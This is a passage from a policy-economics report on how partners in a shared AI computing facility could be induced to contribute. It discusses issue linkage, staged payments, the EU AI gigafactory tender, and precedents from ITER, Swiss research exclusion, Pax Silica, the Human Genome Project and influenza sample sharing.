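A cheaper facility could still be useful if its partners treated it as an outside option. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht himself recommends combining home-grown models somewhat behind the frontier with deals to import the best ones. In the Nash example, B gained 100 by raising its alternative by 200, and European buyers with a decent model of their own could likewise get better prices and contract terms from American companies. Having that model would do less to prevent another suspension, because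 a better alternative gives a country leverage only over people who are bargaining with it, and Leicht believes that the officials behind the June order did not seriously consider its effect on allies.

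## Can linking compute to other issues raise contributions?

A partner with little leverage over computing may have something else that the others want, such as safety testers, medical data or a large market. Linkage means making agreement or benefits on one issue depend on conduct on another. Governments can use linkage to trade concessions, which affects whether a partner pledges compute. They can also threaten to withdraw a benefit on one issue if a partner breaks a promise on another, which affects whether it delivers the compute it pledged.

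### Trading compute for testing

Suppose country A has spare processors and country B has a good team of safety testers. Supplying compute would leave A worse off by 4 and B better off by 10. Supplying testing would leave B worse off by 3 and A better off by 9. If they negotiate each issue separately and no money changes hands, neither has a reason to help the other. If they negotiate both together, they can trade compute for testing, and A gains 5 and B gains 7.

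| What the deal includes | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | −4 | 10 |
| Testing only | 9 | −3 |
| Compute and testing | 5 | 7 |
| Compute, testing and A's export controls | 7 | −1 |

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in International Organization (1979) that linking issues can benefit both sides by making possible deals that would fail if negotiated separately. Most of the well-known proposals for linkage at the time came from countries that wanted to use their strength on one issue as leverage on others. According to Vaaßen, linkage in Tollison and Willett's account replaces cash payments between governments, but becomes harder to arrange when many countries take part or each has many interests to satisfy. Some governments have made such trades in public health, exchanging virus samples for vaccines.

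*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) names James Sebenius as the other pioneer. Sebenius (1983) examined what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Adding an issue can make a deal possible, as testing does here, but it can also give all the gains to the stronger side or prevent agreement.

In the last row of the table, the deal fails because A insists that B also adopt A's export controls, which are worth 2 to A but cost B 8. B would lose 1 by signing, so it refuses, and both countries miss out on a deal that would have benefited them without the controls. A could still get B to sign by paying it 2. That would leave A with the same 5 it would have had without the controls, and B with 1 instead of 7.

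### Using one issue to enforce another

Even the simple exchange may fail if A supplies its compute in January and B's testers are not due until June. B can use the compute and save 3 by keeping its testers at home. It will send them only if it expects to lose more than 3 by breaking its word.

Suppose a partner would gain 10 by withholding the GPU-hours it pledged, and the others would respond by ending a computing arrangement worth 8 to it. That threat won't deter it. The same countries also warn one another about cyberattacks. If the partner broke that agreement, it would gain 5 and lose future warnings worth 9, so the agreement holds with 4 to spare. If the others threaten to end both arrangements after any breach, the partner would gain 10 and lose 17 by withholding the GPU-hours. It would gain 15 and still lose 17 by breaking both promises, so it keeps both.

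Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out this logic for companies that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. They also found that linking identical markets makes no difference. If the cyber agreement had the same numbers as the computing one, the partner would gain 20 and lose 16 by breaking both, so it would still cheat. If it instead gained 10 and lost 12 from each breach, both agreements would hold without a link. Linkage works in the example only because one agreement has spare enforcement power that the other lacks.

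Agreements can also differ in how soon cheating is punished. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example in which δ is the value today of one euro received next period. Two firms that meet every period will keep prices high if δ is at least 0.5. In a second market, where they in effect meet every other period, δ² must be at least 0.5, which requires a δ of at least 0.707. If the firms link the two markets, they need only δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least 0.618. Firms with a δ of 0.65 would therefore cheat in the second market if it stood alone, but not if it were linked to the first. An AI facility might use this by linking a contribution that comes due every few years, such as a new machine, to a benefit the partner receives every month.

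Economists have since applied the idea to governments. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, concludes that countries would usually do best with a single agreement that pools all their enforcement power. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, finds, however, that when governments already cooperate about as far as their threats allow, and so have little enforcement power to spare, linking unrelated issues strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Limão cites a 1992 laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason in which cooperation rose in one market and fell in another. Partners that linked computing to trade might therefore get more GPU-hours but also higher tariffs.

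In both models, linkage can add enforcement power when a partner gains less from breaking two promises together than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. A partner might have promised time on two machines when its own companies need only one. Withholding either machine would gain it 10, but withholding both might gain it only 12, and under the linked punishment it would lose both arrangements. With chips and engineers, the gain from withholding both is probably more than the sum, because engineers kept at home are more useful with chips to work on. Spagnolo shows that separate agreements can sometimes do better in such cases, if independent agencies run them and can't easily break their promises together.

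The evidence from companies is mixed. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, note that earlier studies, several of them of airlines, generally found that meeting in many markets raises prices. But they estimated that the potential effect was small for two firms that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. In their model, linking markets can help cooperation most when one firm finds it easier to cooperate in one market and the other firm finds it easier in the other. Two countries that are both dependable on trade and both unreliable on computing would not differ in this way, though a study of two food markets is only weak evidence about treaties.

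### The ITER site

The EU, Japan, the United States, Russia, China and South Korea were planning ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, when they disagreed about where to build it. From December 2003 the United States and South Korea backed Rokkasho in northern Japan, while Russia and China backed Cadarache in southern France. The partners couldn't divide one reactor between two sites, and the EU hinted that it might build at Cadarache without Japan.

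In the spring of 2005 the EU and Japan worked out compensation for the losing side before they had agreed which side would lose. Since either might lose, both had a reason to make the compensation generous. Japan withdrew its bid to host at Rokkasho that June. It would pay 10% of the construction cost, but its companies would get up to 20% of the contracts and its citizens about 20% of the staff posts. The EU also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, and the Japanese diplomat Kaname Ikeda got the job. The EU agreed to pay half the cost of a separate set of fusion projects, most of them in Japan, worth about €678 million in total.

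The EU took on most of the cost, including half of ITER's construction and about €339 million for the separate projects. It also gave up a tenth of all the construction contracts, worth around €500 million based on the roughly €5 billion the partners then expected to spend on construction. This didn't increase the EU's spending, but it moved the work from European companies to Japanese ones.

The bargain didn't raise Japan's share of ITER, since Japan paid the same 10% as the other non-host partners. But it ended a deadlock of about 18 months and added new money for fusion research, half of it from Japan. Some of that money went to computing. France supplied Helios, a supercomputer that European and Japanese fusion scientists shared at Rokkasho from 2012 to 2016.

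Partners in an AI facility with a single campus could copy the method by agreeing, before choosing the site, that the runner-up would get the safety-testing centre or a smaller cluster. But they would have to deliver it much faster. JT-60SA, the fusion machine that Japan and the EU built under the 2005 bargain, first produced plasma in 2023, and no government would give up a computing site for a cluster that took 18 years to arrive.

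### Switzerland's exclusion from EU programmes

The EU has twice withheld research cooperation from Switzerland over disputes about other issues. In February 2014 Swiss voters backed limits on immigration, and their government then declined to sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatians. The EU reduced Switzerland to partial membership of Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. Switzerland later ratified the protocol and became a full member in 2017.

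The second dispute lasted longer. In May 2021 the Swiss government abandoned talks on a treaty that would have set the rules for Swiss access to the EU's market. The European Commission then kept Switzerland out of Horizon Europe, the next research programme, and Digital Europe, which funds computing. This also shut it out of EuroHPC, because a non-EU country has to be associated with one of these programmes to take part. Switzerland kept its share of LUMI, which it had already helped to fund.

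Swiss researchers lost the chance to win the EU's most prestigious grants, and their government paid for substitutes. The EU also lost out, because the Commission was turning away a willing contributor. The Swiss parliament had approved about 6.15 billion francs for EU programmes from 2021 to 2027, although Swiss researchers would have won much of it back. Scientists in EU countries lost Swiss funding and partners over a dispute they had no part in. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, also gave it a good alternative to EuroHPC.

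In September 2021 the Swiss parliament released 1.3 billion francs for poorer EU countries, which it had held back during an earlier dispute, but Switzerland remained excluded from the EU programmes. Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a wider package in December 2024, and Swiss researchers could apply for most EU research grants again from January 2025. A formal agreement on the programmes followed in November 2025. If Switzerland ratifies the whole package, its payments to poorer EU countries will rise from 130 million to 350 million francs a year in 2030.

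Contributions to joint research therefore fell for about four years and then recovered, while contributions on another issue may rise. It is unclear how much the exclusion would explain any such rise, because the package also covers electricity and access to the EU market. The Croatian case is better evidence that such pressure can work, since Switzerland regained full membership after taking the one specific step required of it. For a computing facility, though, excluding a partner that wants to pay is an expensive threat to carry out, because the others lose its contribution for as long as the dispute lasts.

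### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other AI inputs. India became the tenth signatory in February 2026. News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) lists what India was expected to contribute, including skilled workers, mineral processing and investment in AI infrastructure. By the end of June, the members included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Greece, according to The National. One benefit offered to members was "Pax Pass", a plan to speed their shipments of valuable AI goods through Panama.

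In November the US government asked members to go further, and on the 15th it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine of them: Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The ten governments linked secure supply chains to protecting sensitive technology, guarding ports and data networks, and enforcing one another's controls. They also planned working groups, and the US proposed five topics for them, including AI security and "pro-innovation" policy.

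The signatories pledged no compute or money in the declaration, so there is no sign yet that the linkage has raised contributions. That could change, since officials discussed what the groups might produce over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The signatories' main concession so far has been to accept some pressure to follow each other's controls, which in practice will often mean American ones.

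Neither the EU nor any of its member countries signed. Before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported concerns about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to make its own rules. Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* reports that some governments feared loose terms such as "sensitive technologies" would let Washington impose new restrictions and expect allies to follow. They remembered a 2025 American plan, withdrawn before it took effect, that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to some EU countries. They also worried that the US would use the policy working group to press for changes to the EU's AI Act.

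The two sides also disagreed about what to call the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", although its executive order defines the term as artificial intelligence, as Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*. The European Commission wanted a note to make that clear. The final declaration has a similar footnote, so terminology alone probably didn't keep the EU out. The EU may have run out of time, because the member governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only four days before the ceremony. But if the regulatory demands were the obstacle, the EU was in the same position as country B when A added export controls to a deal that B would otherwise have liked.

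Members also can't be sure that joining protects them. On the day Singapore signed, the US issued the rule that requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore and other countries. In June, 35 countries signed a separate Pax Silica declaration on the opportunities of AI while the ban on foreign access to Fable 5 was still in force. Both restrictions may have had good security reasons. But threatening to withdraw benefits gives partners little reason to cooperate if they might lose those benefits anyway.

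### When linkage backfires

Critics of Pax Silica see it as coercion. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Euronews as reporting that France, one of the most vocal sceptics, described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Whether a deal is coercive depends on what would happen without it. In the original example, both countries are better off than with no deal. Suppose instead that B already buys chips from A and benefits by 12, and A threatens to stop the sales unless B supplies free testing. B will comply, since it would lose 12 without the chips and only 3 by testing, and contributions will rise. But B is now 3 worse off than before the threat and has a good reason to find another supplier.

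Any linked punishment leaves the punished partner worse off, even if all the partners accepted it in advance. But the partners could reasonably treat it as part of the bargain if the founding agreement names the breaches that would trigger it and the benefits a partner could lose. Naming these would also stop a strong partner from adding new conditions each time it wanted something.

Large packages are also fragile. A research ministry may be responsible for compute, a health ministry for medical data and a trade ministry for export controls, and any of them can block the deal. If each of four issues independently has an 80% chance of approval, a package that needs all four succeeds only 41% of the time. With separate agreements, some of the four would probably still be approved. But some issues can't be separated, as when a country would accept an agreement on compute only in exchange for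 one on testing, so partners should link only the issues that depend on each other.

Disputes can also spread from one issue to another. Limão reports that the World Trade Organization allowed Ecuador to suspend its intellectual-property obligations towards the EU because of a dispute over bananas. This gave a small country a way to retaliate, though possibly at the expense of companies outside the banana trade. *Linkage Politics* adds that a breach in domestic politics may trigger a breakdown of cooperation abroad, much as the Swiss vote on immigration hurt physicists and biologists.

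The damage is greatest when partners can't tell cheating from bad luck. A country may deliver too few GPU-hours because it kept them for its own firms, or because a cooling system broke. Thomas illustrates the problem with two markets where nobody cheats, but each has a one-in-four chance of a setback. If a setback ends cooperation only in the market where it occurs, cooperation ends in both markets 6% of the time. If a setback in either market ends cooperation in both, this happens 44% of the time.

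Partners could instead forgive a shortfall on one issue and punish only when a country falls short on both. In the same example, innocent setbacks would then end cooperation only 6% of the time. But Thomas shows that partners can exploit this leniency when setbacks are rare. A partner can cheat on its computing pledge, rely on everything else going well, and blame the missing hours on bad luck. Careful metering would make that excuse harder to use.

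## Do staged commitments make pledges larger or more reliable?

Metering can reveal that a partner is withholding computing power, but only after the others have paid. Partners can limit their losses by releasing their contributions in steps, each of which depends on what the others have done so far. A government may also promise more under a staged commitment, because it can stop contributing if the project goes badly. The EU is trying something similar with its AI gigafactories, for which it has offered up to €5 billion but firmly committed only €1 billion.

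### Paying in ten steps

Suppose partners A and B each promise 100 to a facility, and every 10 that either pays gives each of them benefits worth 6. If both keep their promises, each pays 100 and receives benefits worth 120, a gain of 20. If A pays its full 100 at the start and B then pays nothing, A receives benefits worth only 60 and loses 40.

If partners A and B each pay in ten steps of 10, A can stop as soon as B misses a payment. A has then paid one step more than B, which cost it 10 and brought it 6. A therefore loses 4 from B's default, instead of the 40 it would lose if it had paid all 100 at once.

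This assumes that a partly built facility is useful. If a training run can't start until the partners have paid all 200, and B stops at the seventh step, A has spent 70 and gained nothing. The steps kept A from paying much more than B, but both have wasted their money. Partners therefore gain most from staging when each step buys something that works on its own, such as a cluster that researchers can use while the next one is being built.

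### The problem of the last step

At the tenth step, A would pay 10 and get back 6. No later payment depends on what it does, so A saves 4 by keeping its money, and so does B. At the ninth step, both can foresee that neither will pay at the tenth whatever happens, so they have no reason to pay at the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the partners never start.

Cooperation can survive if there is always another step to come, because partner A then weighs what it saves by skipping a payment against what it loses if partner B stops paying for good. Skipping a payment of 10 saves A 4, and each later round in which both pay 10 is worth 2 to it. If A is patient, it will pay as long as the payment is no more than a third of what it has left to give, including that payment. If each partner pledges 100, the first three steps could be about 33, 22 and 15, and each partner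 would have paid about 98 after ten steps. Ten equal steps would fail because the ninth payment of 10 would be half of the 20 each partner had left.

Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas worked out a general version in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002). In their model, two players interact repeatedly with no fixed end, and each can raise its level of cooperation but never lower it. Since neither can take back what it has given, the only punishment is to give no more. A player that gives too much at once has little left to withhold, so cooperation has to grow gradually. If the benefits of further cooperation diminish smoothly, cooperation stays below the level that would be best for both, because the threat of losing the last small gains is too weak to deter free-riding. The loss shrinks as the players become more patient.

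Waiting may be a problem for a compute facility because chips age so quickly. Partners that protect themselves by paying in small installments also delay most of the benefit.

### A reward for finishing

A large benefit on completion can give partners a reason to make the last payment. In the example, suppose each partner gets an extra 30 once all 200 has been paid, perhaps because the facility can then train a model that it couldn't before. If B makes its last payment, A's own last payment costs 10 and brings 36, so A will pay too. Both partners then also have reason to pay at the ninth step, provided that a missed payment there would make both stop. A would save 4 by skipping its ninth payment but lose the 32 it would have gained from the tenth step.

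*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) models a project that partners can fund in stages. In each period, any number of partners can pay any amount, and all of them see the running total. The project brings some benefit as the money accumulates and may bring a jump in benefit on completion. If the jump is large enough, patient partners can complete a project over several periods even when none of them would have paid anything in a single round. But completion isn't guaranteed, because if each partner expects the others to pay nothing, paying nothing may still be its best choice.

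A large reward at the end also tempts each partner to skip its last payment. If A does so and leaves the facility 10 short, B would rather pay another 10 than lose benefits worth 36. If A expects that, it will leave the last payment to B. Anat Admati and Motty Perry reached a more pessimistic result for a similar situation in *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991). In their model, two partners take turns contributing, can't recover what they have paid, and get nothing until the project is complete.

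Suppose the finished project is worth 150 to each partner, and waiting one turn reduces that value by 10%. If A could leave the last payment to B, A would lose 15 by waiting, so A will pay at most 15 to finish now. Similar limits apply to the earlier payments. If every extra euro costs a partner the same, the two will pay no more than 150 in total. They would finish a project that cost 140, which either would have paid for alone, but not one that cost 200, even though it would be worth 300 to them together.

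Admati and Perry mostly assume that doubling a payment more than doubles the burden on a partner, as it might for a ministry with a tight annual budget. Splitting the bill then has some value, but worthwhile projects can still fail. They also examine a version in which partners make pledges and pay nothing until the pledges cover the whole cost. This works better because a partner that goes first can't end up paying for an unfinished project.

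A partner's threat to abandon a nearly finished project is more believable in Marx and Matthews's model than in Admati and Perry's. In Marx and Matthews's model, partners decide at the same time, so each may stop paying because it expects the others to stop. In Admati and Perry's, one partner moves last, and its threat is hard to believe when it can see that a small payment would finish the job. Governments that approve annual budgets in the same few months probably resemble the partners in Marx and Matthews's model for most of a project's life, and those in Admati and Perry's near the end.

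### Groups that build up a shared good

*The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016), by Marco Battaglini, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey, reports a laboratory experiment in which groups built up a shared good that lasted from round to round. Members of some groups could only add to it, while members of others could also take some back. Both kinds of group built too little and too slowly, and the groups that allowed withdrawals ended up with less. Both still built more than the theory predicted for players who respond only to the current stock, and some players seemed to react to how others had behaved earlier.

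That result implies that money already spent on a shared machine is a better contribution than processors that a state can take back. The seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative are considering reserving time on public machines, which each state could presumably take back by cancelling its reservation.

*Giving Little by Little* (John Duffy, Jack Ochs and Lise Vesterlund, 2007) also tested Marx and Matthews's theory directly, comparing groups that contributed in a single round with groups that could contribute over several. The groups with several rounds gave more, but the increase didn't depend on a jump in benefit at the end or on whether members could respond to what the others had given. So staging contributions seems to raise them, but perhaps not because people threaten to stop. If people give more because they feel more comfortable giving small amounts, the effect may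 not carry over to finance ministries.

### Conditions, thresholds and refunds

Partners can also make a pledge depend on an event instead of a date. France has promised to order €100 million of computing from a gigafactory "selected on French soil", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. If no French site is selected, France doesn't owe the money. The condition probably makes the pledge larger, because the money would also support investment in France. But the total of such pledges can overstate what partners will pay. Five countries (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) are competing for three large gigafactories, so some of their pledges will lapse unless they bid together.

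A minimum-participation clause makes an agreement take effect only when enough partners have joined. Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. It was to enter into force once seven had ratified it, provided they included Switzerland, the host, and together owed at least 75% of the budget. Britain and France, the largest payers, each owed just under 24%, so neither could block CERN alone. The clause protected the first states to ratify from having to pay for a laboratory with too few members. It also denied most signatories the veto they would have had under a unanimity rule. The convention took effect in September 1954.

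Refunds are difficult to get once the money has been spent. One solution is a bank guarantee. In guidance issued before the gigafactory tender, EuroHPC JU said that a consortium paid in advance for computing time should provide one. If the consortium failed to deliver, the bank would presumably repay the governments.

In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed adding a small bonus to the refund. In the earlier example of a facility that needs all five partners, each pays 100 and gets 150 if it succeeds. Suppose a sponsor promises that if the facility fails to reach its target, each partner that paid will get back 105. A partner then gains 50 by paying if the other four pay, and 5 if any of them doesn't, so paying is better either way. The sponsor risks at most 20, and pays nothing if all five partners pay.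 The scheme needs a willing sponsor, but an EU budget measured in billions could easily absorb such a risk.

### The gigafactory tender

Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150, adopted in January 2026, tasked EuroHPC with supporting AI gigafactories. Governments could either help pay for the computing hardware or commit to buying computing time of equivalent value. The tender that opened on 30 July uses purchase commitments. Private consortia would build and run up to seven gigafactories. Eighteen EU states have signed the joint procurement agreement.

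EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the support into two phases:

| | Each of four medium projects | Each of three large projects | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Extra EU money, phase two (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Minimum processors, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum processors after phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

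The processor figures are in H100-equivalents. States must at least match the EU's funding in each phase, and several states can share the cost of one project. If all seven projects go ahead, the EU would spend at most €1 billion of its €5 billion in phase one. Minimum matching by states would bring those figures to €2 billion of €10 billion.

The governments would pay nothing while the consortium was building. The consortium would have up to 18 months after signing to get the first processors working and pass a technical audit. Once it passed, the governments would pay in instalments over five years, so a large project that got €200 million from each side would receive about €80 million a year. If the machine never worked, the governments would lose time but little money, and the private investors would bear most of the loss.

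The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, which the member governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. A consortium that meets all its phase-one requirements could still get no expansion money because of an unrelated budget dispute, such as one over farm subsidies. If the money is available, EuroHPC and the states will sign new contracts, and each consortium will have up to 12 months to expand and must then pass another audit.

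That makes the tender a weak example of staging as theorists describe it, where a partner earns the next step by its conduct. The tender also commits bidders more firmly than the EU, since bidders must submit a binding plan to reach full size in phase two, while the EU promises the extra money only if funds are available. In earlier guidance, EuroHPC did not foresee a consortium dropping out between funded phases and suggested that doing so would probably lead to penalties.

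The EU may not spend the full €5 billion even if the budget passes. It can contribute at most 17% of hardware costs, so a large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on hardware to receive the full €1 billion. But EuroHPC estimates the total investment per gigafactory, including buildings, at €4–5 billion or somewhat more. A gigafactory with €4 billion of hardware could get at most €680 million from the EU.

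Bidders know that much of the money is uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a second-hand account based on three participants in the application process, reports doubts about phase two and about whether enough companies want to rent computing for training. EuroHPC's guidance counts storage, networks, cooling and software as well as AI chips towards public funding, although the Fakti.bg article says the funding covers only the chips. The consortium must pay for the building, electricity and staff. Deutsche Telekom, which is considering a joint bid, is also wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

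### Missing bids and matching money

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC had extended the tender deadline from 12 November to 3 December 2026 and that no offers had arrived. This is weak evidence that bidders had lost interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for contracts this large often wait until the last days.

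In early November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 so that all member states would have time to "complete their national budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments", according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It also cancelled every draft and bid already in its system for technical reasons and asked bidders to resubmit them. At the end of the month, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that large projects had until 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare.

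The delay for the medium projects is more revealing because states were supposed to have settled their funding before the tender opened. The regulation requires a state to commit in advance to paying its share of any gigafactory chosen in its territory. EuroHPC's guidance let a state that had not finished its 2026 budget commit provisionally, as long as it made a firm commitment six weeks before bids were due. Under the original timetable, that firm commitment was due by 1 October, but five weeks after that date EuroHPC was giving states more time.

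The delay seems to have happened because states needed more time, not because of an open dispute over who should pay. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it "very regrettable" but said the states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports her saying that some countries interested in the smaller gigafactories still had to organise their budgets and get parliamentary decisions.

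A consortium can't complete its financing until it knows what the government will pay, but a parliament may not want to set money aside for a project that could lose the competition. EuroHPC tried to solve this by asking governments for a firm promise while leaving the exact amount open until the award. A government can then promise "up to" a sum, but its finance ministry still has to budget for the maximum.

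Interest in the scheme was strong when expressing it required no commitment. Virkkunen recalled that the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations. Several serious consortia remain. Spain's includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica. Another, led by the telecoms company Telia, would put sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. But the 77 early proposals are weak evidence of how many companies will invest billions, as a government's early pledge is of what its parliament will approve.

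### Caution and speed

Whether phase one is large enough depends on the user. A medium gigafactory would start with 25,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the Jupiter supercomputer, which is plenty for most universities and hospitals. But EuroHPC and the states would share the machine with commercial customers. They can cover at most 34% of hardware costs, and if they got the same share of computing time, they would have the equivalent of 8,500 H100s. For a very large training run, the operator must make its best efforts to give them a single undivided block, but does not have to guarantee one.

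Phase one is small for frontier AI. The seven projects together would start with 220,000 H100-equivalents, spread across at least seven sites. The Centre for Future Generations wanted around 310,000 GB200 chips, each faster than an H100, for one European project. If the EU aims to compete at the frontier, a cautious first phase may produce disappointing results that weaken the case for paying for the second.

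The timetable also gives governments little chance to learn from phase one. Virkkunen hoped in November 2026 that projects could begin within a year. If consortia signed contracts in November 2027 and took the full 18 months, their first processors would start running in May 2029. The next EU budget is due to begin in January 2028, so governments would have to decide how much to set aside for phase two before seeing any phase-one results. If they waited for those results, the first chips would be a few years old by the time the phase-two chips arrived.

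Delays hurt bidders too. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid for České Radiokomunikace, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a 100-megawatt American site, a full medium gigafactory of 120 megawatts would lose about $650 million for each year of delay, roughly as much as the EU would contribute to it in total.

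Each review also gives both sides a chance to renegotiate. By phase two, a consortium will have paid for a site and arranged power for far more processors than it has installed. The governments could use that to demand better terms. The consortium also has some leverage, because replacing it would take years. EuroHPC has tried to limit that leverage by requiring that each unit of computing performance in phase two cost no more than the consortium offered at the start. This protects the governments against a price rise, but if newer chips halve the cost of a unit and the price stays level, the consortium would keep most of the saving.

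Staged commitments probably work best with a small number of steps. If each review carries a 5% chance that a partner pulls out, a project with ten reviews gets through all of them 60% of the time, and one with two reviews 90% of the time. But with only two steps, the first has to be large, so a partner that pays it has more to lose.

Partners could get some of the protection with fewer new negotiations by making the next step automatic. An agreement might release the money or GPU-hours once the machine passes its audit and every partner has delivered at least 90% of what it owed. A government that wanted to stop would then have to do so openly rather than let the project lapse through inaction. Parliaments would still control their annual budgets, so partners would do well to put the money for the next step in a joint account before the current step ends.

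## What would persuade partners to contribute data?

A partner that supplies GPU-hours month by month can stop when the others default and take back its machines for its own use. Data are more like model weights, because the owner can withhold them but still has them after sharing. Once the others have a copy, though, the owner can't take it back. It can ask them to delete it but has no good way to check that they did.

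Suppose one partner offers ten years of hospital scans in return for 10 million GPU-hours a year for four years. If it hands over all the scans on the first day, the others can stop providing GPU-hours after a year and still keep the scans. Delivering the scans in batches protects the partner less than paying money in instalments would, because the first 100,000 scans probably improve a model more than the next 100,000. The partner keeps some leverage if its hospitals continue to produce new scans that the other partners want.

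### Immediate release in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, deliberately gave up this kind of leverage. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the history of its data sharing. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed that laboratories should put new stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles.

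The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the sequencing and enforced the principles by making rapid release a condition of their grants. Anyone could check the databases to see what a laboratory had deposited, and a laboratory that held data back risked its next grant. Germany, France and Japan had data policies that conflicted with the principles and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. An AI facility could do something similar by withholding GPU-hours from a partner whose data are late.

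Open release also let outsiders free-ride. Celera, an American company sequencing the genome at the same time, could download the public data while selling access to its own. The funders could accept this because they wanted everybody to have the sequence. Governments paying for an AI facility partly to help their own companies may object. The genome funders had also paid the laboratories to produce the data they published, whereas a hospital collected its scans to treat patients and doesn't need the facility's grants.

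### Virus samples for vaccines

Laboratories also shared influenza samples freely for decades, through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had many cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that the country was reacting to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia had given WHO. Others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries provided the viruses and then couldn't afford the products made from them.

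Indonesia withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. Indonesia had unusually strong leverage because influenza viruses change quickly and the samples it had already sent were going out of date. Brazil had less leverage in 2016, when its laws delayed access to Zika virus samples. The talks over access became redundant once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it themselves, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.

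WHO's member states responded to the Indonesian dispute with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Countries send samples to the laboratory network under one standard contract. A company outside the network that wants samples has to sign a second, legally binding contract with WHO and agree to provide at least two benefits from a list. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* reports that vaccine makers typically promise to give WHO at least 10% of their output during a pandemic, or to reserve that much at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay cash each year for preparedness and emergency response, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*.

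Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026) report in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* that, under the framework, WHO has signed contracts with 17 vaccine makers, which would account for an estimated 87% of production in an influenza pandemic. The contracts give WHO a claim on about 11% of world output. If all goes well, that would be 940 million doses in the first year, or one dose for roughly one person in nine. Companies have also paid more than $350 million, which has supported preparations in 86 countries.

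Rawlings and her co-authors work for WHO, and no influenza pandemic has yet tested the promise of vaccines. They acknowledge that a government could stop the doses at its border, as some rich countries did with Covid-19 vaccines. Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, argues that WHO has failed to secure enough from the industry. She also points out that companies must sign the contracts to get a physical sample but not to download the virus's genetic sequence. As sequences replace samples in vaccine research, a new company could avoid the obligation. Companies that have already signed remain bound even if they use only sequences.

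The framework gives a country little reward for sharing samples. WHO would allocate its doses by risk and need, with priority for developing countries, so a poor country that had sent no samples could still receive vaccine. This is a sensible way to fight a pandemic, but it creates the same incentive problem as allocating a laboratory's GPU-hours purely on merit.

### Paying for data that anyone can download

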